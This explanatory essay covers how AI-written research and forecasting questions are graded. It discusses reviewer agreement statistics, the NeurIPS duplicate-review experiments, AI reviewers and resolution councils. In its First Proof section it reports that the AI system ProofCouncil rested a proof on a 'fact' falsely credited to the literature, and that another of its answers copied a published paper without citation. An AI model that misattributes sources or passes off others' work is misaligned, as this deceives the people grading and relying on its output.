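# Resolver discretion and subjective judgment in grading AI research

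## Resolvers, discretion and measures of agreement

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, research proposals and entire scientific papers. Grading this work means deciding whether it is correct, whether it is new and how much it matters. Some outputs can be checked against a known answer or a set of tests, but for most research someone has to read the work and give a verdict, and another qualified reader might give a different one. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often peer reviewers disagree, mostly with tools from psychological testing, and the same tools apply to AI research.

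A proof from June 2026 shows how two competent people can disagree about a grade. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions are known to their authors but unpublished, and has experts referee the answers. One problem concerned matroids, structures that abstract the notion of linear independence, and asked whether a certain order-reversing symmetry extends from one ordered set to a larger one. ProofCouncil, an AI system built mostly at ETH Zurich, answered with a proof whose crucial step was a "fact" credited to the literature. The literature contains no such fact, since one of the two citations covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the referees thought the missing fact was probably true and agreed that proving it would take substantial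 work, but debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The project's rules reserved "major revisions" for a flaw that needs significant work to repair, and rejection for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable. A gap that someone could probably fill, though nobody has, fits both descriptions, and the editors chose to reject the proof.

The resolver is the person, panel or procedure whose verdict settles a grade or a forecasting question; in First Proof, it was the referees and editors together. Discretion is the room a rule leaves the resolver to reach different verdicts on the same facts, and further rules can reduce it. When the referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin, the editors told them to count a revision as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to make it without their checking the correction. The editors also ruled that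 a comprehensible, correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations. Under that second rule, another ProofCouncil answer passed even though it followed a published paper by the geometer Richard Schwartz line by line in places, including the labels, and never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected the same text immediately. Scientific American still described the line between pass and fail as "somewhat murky".

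Reliability is the degree to which a resolver's verdict would be the same if the judgment were repeated, by a different judge or by the same judge on another day. Validity is whether the verdict tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A referee who failed every proof without a diagram would give perfectly reliable verdicts, but they would not be valid measures of correctness, since a proof can be correct without a diagram.

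### Five questions in one verdict

Part of the difficulty is that a referee's single grade answers several questions at once. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, separates five:

1. Correctness: whether every step of the argument holds up.
2. Fidelity: whether the proof establishes the theorem that the paper announces.
3. Significance: whether the result is new, and important enough to publish.
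4. Understanding: whether other mathematicians can follow the paper and build on it.
5. Credit: who gets the jobs, grants, prizes and attention that follow from publication?

In principle, correctness leaves the least room for taste. If a paper includes a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, a small program can check every step and settle the question, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Fidelity, meaning whether the proof matches the paper's claim, is harder to automate. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced results, counts a proof as faithful to a claim only if both have the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, with the same quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") in the same order. Much of this checking is careful comparison, but a sentence such as "the largest value is 0.37" may mean the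 exact value or a rounded one, and a person has to decide which.

Understanding depends on the reader. Two referees of another First Proof answer both found the mathematics correct, but one asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to follow, while the other called the proof essentially flawless. Significance and credit leave the most room for discretion. No calculation settles either, and Fukui considers them the most exposed to prestige, personal networks and prior belief.

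Measured disagreement doesn't follow this ranking as closely as one would expect. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023) compared the first two reviewers of theoretical articles at the journal *SciPost Physics*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on rigour, supposedly the objective criterion, was 0.40, barely higher than the 0.39 for significance and 0.36 for originality. In a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, described in *Structured peer review*, reviewers agreed 72% of the time about a manuscript's flow and structure, but only 52% of the time about whether its statistics were appropriate and well described. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so the comparison is rough. Still, judges can disagree even about a question that has a right answer, because finding it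 takes time and specialist knowledge, which they have in different amounts.

Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, which draws on 95 interviews with editors and publishers, describes how top mathematics journals limit the work of checking papers. They ask senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance, and send it for a full check only if the opinion is favourable. A paper rejected at this first stage has been judged on importance alone, although its author may be told only that it was rejected.

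### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different judges give the same output the same verdict. The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which they agree. Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 AI outputs pass or fail. Both pass 20, both fail 56, and each passes 12 that the other fails. They agree on 76%, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each judge passes 32% of the outputs and fails 68%. If they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass about 10% of the outputs (0.32 × 0.32) and both fail about 46% (0.68 × 0.68), for a total agreement of about 56%.

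Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here kappa is (0.76 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.45, so the two judges' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Kappa is 1 when judges always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. Researchers often call a value between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but the statisticians who introduced that label admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary.

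Kappa depends on how common passes are. In each row below, the judges agree on 76 outputs, and each judge passes 12 that the other fails. The rows differ only in how many of the 76 are passes.

| Both pass | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 76% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 56 | 76% | 56% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 74 | 76% | 76% | 0.00 |

In the last row nearly every output fails, so two judges who failed outputs at random at the same rates would agree almost as often as these two do. Some of the drop in kappa reflects real disagreement, since each judge passed 14 outputs but they had only two in common, about as many as expected by chance. But kappa can also fall because good outputs are rarer, even if the judges are just as accurate. Suppose each judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike, and their mistakes are independent.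 Kappa is then 0.64 if half the outputs are good, but 0.25 if only one in twenty is. Kappas from two studies with very different pass rates are therefore poor evidence that one panel judged better than the other.

Some researchers respond by changing the statistic. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, compares Cohen's kappa with an alternative version and uses the comparison to argue that journal review is not as unreliable as its reputation suggests. The alternative gives credit for agreement on the common verdict. But the kappa of zero in the last row is more useful for finding the few good results in a large pile of AI output, because it shows that those judges share no view about which results are good.

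Kappa can also be low when judges are perfect at one part of the task. Suppose a fifth of submitted proofs are wrong, and two referees both catch every wrong one, but each accepts only half of the correct ones, based on taste and independently of the other. They agree 60% of the time, against 52% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.17. Fukui cites Löwe for the general point that agreement figures are not enough to tell whether referees judge correctness reliably. The obvious remedy is to ask Fukui's questions one at a time and compute agreement for each.

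Graders can agree very closely when they have an answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three other AI models then judged whether each review had caught each planted error, so they only had to check for known errors. The verdicts of any two judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, and kappa was always within 0.01 of the correlation.

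Cohen's kappa handles two judges and treats all disagreements as equal. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even when some grades are missing, and lets the analyst weight disagreements by size. On a four-step scale like First Proof's, if the analyst treats the steps as evenly spaced and squares the distances, a disagreement between "flawless" and "reject" counts nine times as much as one between "flawless" and "minor revisions".

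For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from the outputs, as opposed to the judges or noise. The version that Thelwall and Hołyst recommend for journal review is

ICC = (MS_papers − MS_reviewers) / (MS_papers + (*k* − 1) × MS_reviewers)

where *k* is the number of reviewers per paper, MS_papers measures how far papers' average scores spread, and MS_reviewers measures how far reviewers of the same paper spread around its average. On the pass-fail example with 32% passes, kappa, alpha and ICC all come to about 0.45. The choice between them matters more with longer scales and larger panels.

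ICC is the share of variance that comes from real differences between outputs, so it depends on how varied the outputs are. If those differences contribute a variance of 4 and the judges contribute 6, the ICC is 0.4. If only the best outputs are kept and the variance between them is 0.5, the same judges produce an ICC of 0.08. One study of 25 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded estimated agreement at zero, and later writers mistakenly cited it as proof that peer review is arbitrary. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed complete ranges of applications, 2,076 at the same agency and 72 at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and got estimates above 0.6. When they kept only the top proposals, estimates of zero became quite plausible. An experiment that shows judges only hand-picked AI outputs could lead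 to the same mistake. Clustered scores also explain how Thelwall and Hołyst's reviewers could be within one point of each other 86% of the time on a six-point scale, yet have ICCs of 0.40 or less.

Test-retest reliability asks how far one judge gives the same output the same verdict on two occasions. Set beside inter-rater agreement, it helps to separate taste from carelessness. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with her own scores a month later and at 0.3 with a colleague's. On the simplest model, 30% of the variation reflects something both judges see in the outputs, 40% is her own settled taste, and the remaining 30% is noise such as fatigue or a hurried reading. Written criteria might reduce the taste. A second reading by the same judge would reduce only the noise. (If she remembers her first verdict, the 0.7 flatters her.)

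### What a panel buys

Averaging several judges cancels some of what is peculiar to each. The Spearman-Brown formula says how much. If one judge has reliability *r*, the average of *k* comparable judges has

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.3, three judges give 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. Nine give 0.79, so reaching 0.8 takes ten. The second and third judges together add about as much as the next seven.

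A starting value of 0.3 is realistic. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean correlation between reviewers of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. Referees who never miss an error could produce that kappa, as the calculation above shows, and so could referees who miss many. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reliability appears to be no higher in the natural sciences than in the humanities, and no higher in the 2000s than in the 1970s. Averaging reviewers' scores gives funding agencies roughly the gain in reliability that the formula predicts. Erosheva and colleagues collected figures showing that a single reviewer for the Australian Research Council had a reliability of 0.15, while an average of about four reviewers had a reliability of 0.44. Panels of ten are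 rare because of their cost. First Proof recruited thirty experts for ten problems and assigned two or three to each solution.

Averaging judges' scores can also hide the information a reader most needs. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe two assessments of OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry. Neither confirms an error, but one recommends minor revision, while the other recommends major revision because several analytic steps are too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining the two into an intermediate score, which would hide that the proof has not been fully checked. Adding judges helps when their differences are noise, but when one judge has found a specific problem, the panel would do better to examine it.

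An editor may even want low agreement. Lee (2012) argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that reviewers who accept the same criteria can legitimately interpret and apply them differently, so low reliability alone does not discredit peer review. An editor who picks one referee for technique and another for breadth should expect their grades to differ.

### Agreement without validity

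Reliability limits validity. If judges' errors are independent, the correlation between a score and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. When a single judge's reliability is 0.3, that limit is about 0.55 for one judge, 0.75 for a panel of three and 0.90 for a panel of ten. Agreement alone does not show that a panel comes close to these limits.

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, mainly because they can share biases. The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that judges have in common as signal. Suppose a third of the shared variance in their scores comes from a liking for polished prose, unrelated to the quality of the research. Adding judges pushes reliability towards 1, but the panel's average becomes a stable measure of quality mixed with polish, and its correlation with quality alone never rises above about 0.82. Shared bias is an obvious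 worry with model judges, because several of them may have learned the same habits from similar training data. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* treats agreement between AI systems that rest on the same "ground of trust" as no evidence of fidelity at all. That is stricter than the statistics require, since two such systems can still make different errors and catch each other's, but it is a sensible default when nobody knows how much the systems share.

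Judges who hear each other's views pose a similar problem. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) examines how astronomers rank proposals for time on the ALMA telescope in Chile. Reviewers first scored alone and then met as a panel. Discussion brought them closer. Afterwards, when one reviewer placed a proposal in the top tenth, a second did so 34% of the time. Someone may have explained a point the others had missed, or the most confident person may have prevailed. Agreement rises either way, so only scores recorded before the discussion count as independent evidence. First Proof's referees worked in the same building for two days. The organisers let them ask each other mathematical questions for clarification only and told them to make their own judgments.

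Measuring validity directly requires an external standard to compare the panel's judgments with, and Erosheva and colleagues point out that peer review has no accepted gold standard. Researchers often use citations instead, which critics say miss novelty and rigour. Reviewers at the German medical journal agreed substantially about which manuscripts to accept, but their recommendations had no association with how often other researchers later cited the papers.

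## The NeurIPS experiments in reviewing the same papers twice

A conference normally gives each paper one verdict, so nobody finds out what other reviewers would have decided. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the same fields. Area chairs oversee a paper's reviews and help decide whether to accept it. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and 166 papers went through both.

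The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew which papers had a second copy, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
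| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's acceptances that the other rejects | 49% | 51% |
| The same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The chance figures assume two committees that each accept about one in four papers at random. The real committees disagreed roughly a third less often than that, so Cohen's kappa is about a third in both years. The same results show agreement on three in four decisions but on only half the acceptances, because most of the agreement is on rejections.

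The split decisions alone are no evidence that reviewers recognise weak papers more reliably than strong ones, even though the committees agreed more often on rejections than on acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 17.5% of the time in 2014 and 14.9% in 2021. Random committees would accept about a quarter of those papers, so the improvement over chance is again about a third.

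Many splits were close calls. In 2021 area chairs could flag decisions that might move up or down a grade, and counting those near misses as agreement lowers the share of split decisions from 23% to 16%. The committees agreed much less on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In 24 cases each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so an author who receives three matching reviews can't assume that another committee would agree.

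The 2014 figures are imprecise because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first one accepted. In the larger experiment, some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better reviews, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. This probably made little difference in the most extreme cases, where authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy, because just two of those 50 papers were accepted.

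### Growth and noise

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of this. Their count slightly understates disagreement in 2021, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and each of these counts as an agreement. Without them, the share of split decisions is 26.6%, still very close to the 2014 figure.

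Only estimates exist for later years. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a statistical model to public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and simulated a second committee for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The model probably understates disagreement. It predicts 21.9% for a conference like NeurIPS 2021, where the actual figure was 26.6%. Huang used final scores, which reviewers settle after reading one another's comments, and any resulting convergence is counted in the model as a reflection of the paper's quality.

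First-round scores are less reassuring. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. Careless reviewing did not cause the decline, at least until 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among reviews of one paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, because reviewers gave fewer high scores and more papers bunched around the acceptance line. Low variance between proposals also makes agreement vanish when judges see only hand-picked ones. Scores carry less information when papers are harder to tell apart or reviewers stop using the top of the scale, even if reviewers are as careful as ever.

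The 2027 round also used a coarser rating scale, and papers had about three reviews each instead of about four. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated in simulations that the share of accepted papers that belong among the best 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points in a year. Noisier scores account for only 0.7 points of that drop. The coarser scale and the missing reviews account for the rest, so growth damaged the process mostly through the rules that came with it.

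### The shared part of a score

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 scores to find out where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the part specific to this reviewer's view of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gives variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively, so harshness explains only about 9% of the variation. Without it, the shared and reviewer-specific parts are almost equal, which is the basis for the common claim that half of a review score is subjective.

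Half may overstate the part of a score that reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence regard their result as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But a half-and-half split implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Applying the formula in reverse to 0.55 gives a shared part of 0.29. The same calculation for 2021, when the correlation was 0.586 and papers usually had four reviewers, gives 0.26. The simulation that Cortes and Lawrence built on their model also overestimates agreement. It predicts that a second committee would keep 63% of accepted papers, but the real one kept half. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper influence each other, as Huang describes, and a model counts the resulting agreement as shared perception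 of quality.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the review scores with citations, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They searched for the 1,264 rejected papers, found 680 of them online or in other venues, and got a correlation of 0.22 for those. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

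The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Accepted papers all have high scores, and this narrow range would shrink the correlation even if scores were equally informative across the whole range. Even among rejected papers, the correlation is weak, at 0.22, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' stated confidence was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

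### Journals and grants

These results are ordinary for peer review. In a meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, a journal reviewer's average reliability was 0.34, which may be too high. Larger studies reported less agreement, with expected reliability falling from 0.40 at 100 manuscripts to 0.34 at 500. Bornmann and colleagues explain that small studies tend to get published only when they find high agreement. When they weighted the studies strictly by precision, the average fell to 0.23.

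The lowest estimate of agreement concerns grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and estimated their agreement at zero. These were the already funded proposals discussed earlier, and their narrow range of quality may explain the result. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee) estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0.37 across all 72 applications to a biomedical programme. The zero estimate is still a problem for a funder that can support fewer than a tenth of its applicants, because that funder must choose among strong proposals, as NeurIPS does when it selects spotlights.

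| Setting | Papers or proposals | Estimated reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 0.26 |
| ICLR 2027, first round (Arbuzov and colleagues) | 40,458 | 0.19 |
| Journals (Bornmann and colleagues) | 19,443 | 0.34 |
| Biomedical grants, all applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 72 | 0.37 |
| NIH grants, funded applications only (Pier and colleagues) | 25 | 0.00 |

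*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts on proposals for European Union research fellowships and training networks, even before the experts discussed them. It suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain this. If nearly every score is high, agreement does not help anyone choose between the proposals.

Discussion increases agreement within a panel but does little to increase it between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, followed four mock panels as they discussed overlapping sets of applications. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 for reviewers' initial scores and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion. Between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion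 and 0.586 after. These results suggest that each group was settling on its own consensus. If reviewers had mainly been correcting each other's mistakes, discussion should have moved separate panels towards the same verdict.

### Noise or different values

Low agreement has two common explanations. Reviewers may be noisy, meaning that they misread, hurry, or would score the same paper differently next week. Or they may rightly value different things, so that one rewards an elegant theory and another wants a method that works on real data. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who holds that too much agreement is a sign that the process is not working, because the reviewers are too alike. A conference can reduce noise with more reviewers or more careful ones, but if reviewers value different things, someone has to decide whose values should count.

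The clearest evidence would be test-retest reliability, meaning how consistently a reviewer scores the same paper twice, but neither NeurIPS experiment measured it, so the available evidence is indirect. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that most research on grant reviewing has looked at agreement between reviewers instead. Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a score specific to one reviewer "subjective", but their model cannot separate an opinion from a mistake, because *ε* includes both.

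The best evidence for different values comes from authors. The 2021 program chairs asked people who had submitted several papers together to rank them, and co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time. They had written the papers, so they can hardly have misread them or missed the main result, though they may have had personal reasons to prefer one, such as having done most of the work on it. NeurIPS area chairs also rarely changed their minds when the program chairs showed them the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split. They called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%. Stubbornness could explain some of this, and the survey covered only 99 of the 203 split decisions.

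Reviewers also differ in how severely they punish the same faults. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes one of the NIH study's researchers as saying that reviewers are "internally consistent" but differ in how they translate the number of weaknesses into a score. That looks more like a personal standard than random error. It isn't necessarily a value worth preserving, though, and a scale with worked examples might remove much of it.

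A third explanation, that reviewers notice different things, fits the most detailed evidence better than either of these. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to split the 2,319 reviews of 298 accepted papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Each paper typically had seven or eight reviewers, who together raised about 27 distinct issues. On average, each reviewer raised a fifth of these, and 81% of issues were raised by only one reviewer. Only about a third of reviewers' claims matched one in the other committee's reviews, even when loosely similar points counted.

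Liu and colleagues found that reviewers overlapped less on concrete claims (31%) than on evaluations such as "the techniques look incremental" (40%). If different values were the main cause of disagreement, reviewers should overlap more on checkable facts. The comparison is imperfect because vague complaints match more easily than specific ones. Still, a reviewer who doesn't mention a missing baseline has probably overlooked it rather than decided that it doesn't matter.

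Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers' mistakes. The AI model checked the criticisms of 101 papers and found that the paper itself contradicted 18% of the concrete ones, for example when a reviewer complained of a missing citation that was in the text. The true rate may be lower, because the check used the published versions and authors could have added the missing material after review. Area chairs' decision notes included 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised and 57% of those that three or more had raised, but incorrect issues were as likely to be included as correct ones.

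Liu and colleagues then tested whether pointing reviewers to the same issues would help. They built a checklist from past criticisms, had an AI model fill it in for each paper, and gave the results to AI models simulating reviewers. They measured squared error against the average verdict of a large pool of unaided reviewers. For committees of three, this error fell by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. A checklist that merely pushed everyone towards the same wrong view would have increased it. In a small study with 20 human participants, the error of a paper ranking fell from 0.48 to 0.22.

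Differences in professional background seem to explain little of the disagreement between reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise predicted how much they agreed. Several did, but most of the effects were small. This is only weak evidence against the values explanation, because two specialists with similar careers can still want different things from a proposal.

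Reviewers do have different values, but these probably explain less of their disagreement than proponents of that explanation suppose. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion arises because reviewers notice different things. Collecting all the criticisms, checking those that can be checked, and only then asking for scores would make better use of the same reviews than averaging them. The disagreement that remained would be a fairer measure of how much reviewers' values differ.

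### Committees of AI reviewers

According to Huang, as of October 2026 the 2014 and 2021 experiments were still the only direct measurements of how often a second human committee would change a conference's decisions. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, describes an experiment modelled on the NeurIPS ones but with AI reviewers. The researchers had AI models rate papers, used a threshold to turn the ratings into acceptances and rejections, and compared the decisions of different models and of the same model run twice. The AI committees were more consistent than the human ones, and a single model's decisions hardly changed between runs.

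Running one model twice is more like asking the same reviewer again than asking a second committee. Agreement between the runs shows that the model has little random noise, but both runs could overlook the same flaw. Using different models is a better comparison, though they may also miss the same flaws.

Reviewers can agree more and still make worse decisions. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion, mostly because reviewers raised low scores. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61% to 58%. Real rebuttals do contain information, so their effect on decisions could be better. Liu and colleagues found that individual criticisms raised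 by both committees at NeurIPS 2021 were no more likely to be correct than those raised by only one.

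## The AI Forecasting Resolution Council and rules for resolving questions

Unlike conference reviewers, who work out what makes a paper good enough while they read it, forecasting platforms try to set the standard in advance, because they score people on whether they predicted the verdict.

A forecasting question has a title, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for settling it as yes, no or void. Forecasters submit probabilities until the question closes. A resolver then compares events with the criteria, and the platform scores each forecast. The hard part is writing unambiguous criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a blog's call for questions about 2026, rules out "Will Congress do a good job?" A better question is whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and a still better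 one names the poll tracker and the update that will settle it. These versions are much easier to settle, but they measure what voters think of Congress rather than whether it did a good job.

Metaculus, a platform where people earn scores for their forecasts instead of trading, has the most detailed rules. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers that criteria "should leave little room for discretion in deciding the resolution". Writers should define their terms, decide edge cases in advance, and say what happens if a data source disappears. They should also imagine handing the question to a clairvoyant, who ought to be able to say definitively whether the criteria were met. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. It also rejects questions that would take its staff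 more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. First Proof's referees worked for two days, so few questions about research quality would qualify without that exception.

These rules still leave Metaculus staff some discretion. They can clarify a question while it is open, if they think that is fair to people who have already made forecasts, and they can replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. They can also void a question, calling it "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them.

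### Who decides

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a question's author usually settles it. In *What will happen in 2026*, the author ruled in the comments that a stock market listing by SpaceX would count as one by xAI, because the two companies had merged. That ruling was quick and sensible, but another user couldn't tell what the author would accept as "continual learning" by an AI. An author who also trades could profit from the ruling. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the author promised not to trade, because they might have to settle it by their own "subjective credence" that an AI could out-forecast the community.

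Metaculus staff resolve public questions, rather than the question authors. If Metaculus considers a question potentially among the most important 1%, it can assign it to a "Resolution Council" of one or more named people instead. On Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes. Manifold's *Self-resolving* mentions a couple of cases where the voters got the outcome wrong.

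A precise rule can also leave the decision to someone outside the platform. In *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a government would announce by 31 July 2026 that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. An announcement is easy to check, but a government can have political reasons to make one early or to stay silent.

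| Who decides | Example | What forecasters have to predict besides the event |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Manifold | How the author reads the words, and whether the author has a stake |
| Platform staff | Metaculus | How literally staff will apply the criteria |
| A named expert | A one-person Metaculus council | The expert's standards, or a replacement's |
| A panel | A larger Metaculus council | Where the majority will fall |
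| Token holders | Polymarket disputes | How the holders will vote |
| An outside body | RAND's AGI question | Whether that body will act |

### A council for loose questions

Around 2019, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of the company Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to settle questions that are hard to resolve well with fixed criteria. The council accompanied a glossary of AI terms for forecasters, which they called a *Dictionary* (Lagerros and Goldhaber, 2019).

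The Council was meant for four kinds of question. The first is about whether something could be done, even if nobody has done it. For example, someone might have predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could very plausibly have produced such a program, but Lagerros and Goldhaber said nobody had bothered to build one. The prediction failed if read literally, but a council could instead judge whether a team with 2020 technology would have succeeded.

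Other questions required comparing an old benchmark with its replacement, or deciding what a term such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" meant. The last kind required the same kind of judgment as grading research, for example about how plausible a particular approach to AI alignment would seem in three years.

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to start with at least five members from different organisations and technical fields, and perhaps grow to twenty or more. They would meet about once a quarter, spend roughly three hours on each batch of questions plus some overhead, and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. A forecasting project could submit a request through the Council's online form and learn within a week whether the Council would take it. Forecasters had to see the exact wording that members would vote on. Members didn't have to give reasons. The plan also called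 for adding their verdicts to the *Dictionary* as guidance for future cases, but a yes or no without reasons gives forecasters little help with the next question.

The organisers also published 76 questions about AI progress in a series of posts called *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*. One was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of high-school mathematics problems by 2021. The question would resolve as yes if there was a credible report of such a score. Without one, it would still resolve as yes if experts judged that a competent lab could very probably have built such a model, or that a model had done something equally impressive on another benchmark.

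It is unclear how much the Council was used. The organisers launched it as a beta version with a public database for its verdicts. In 2023, *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of questions recommended to the funder Open Philanthropy, again proposed a council, saying it would help "if you had a resolution council willing to go through the effort". This wording suggests that no working council was available.

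The same list, also published as *Long list of AI questions*, includes a question about how much risk of human extinction would come from training a much larger AI model. The list doubts that a council should settle this question, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A council is useful when its members will have evidence by the deadline that forecasters lacked, because without it they would only be making another forecast.

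### What tight rules miss

The opposite problem is a question that is easy to settle but misses what its author wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such questions "misaligned". One forecasting tournament asked about violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea, and counted any fatal clash between people from different countries. The organisers wanted to forecast military aggression, but the question was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

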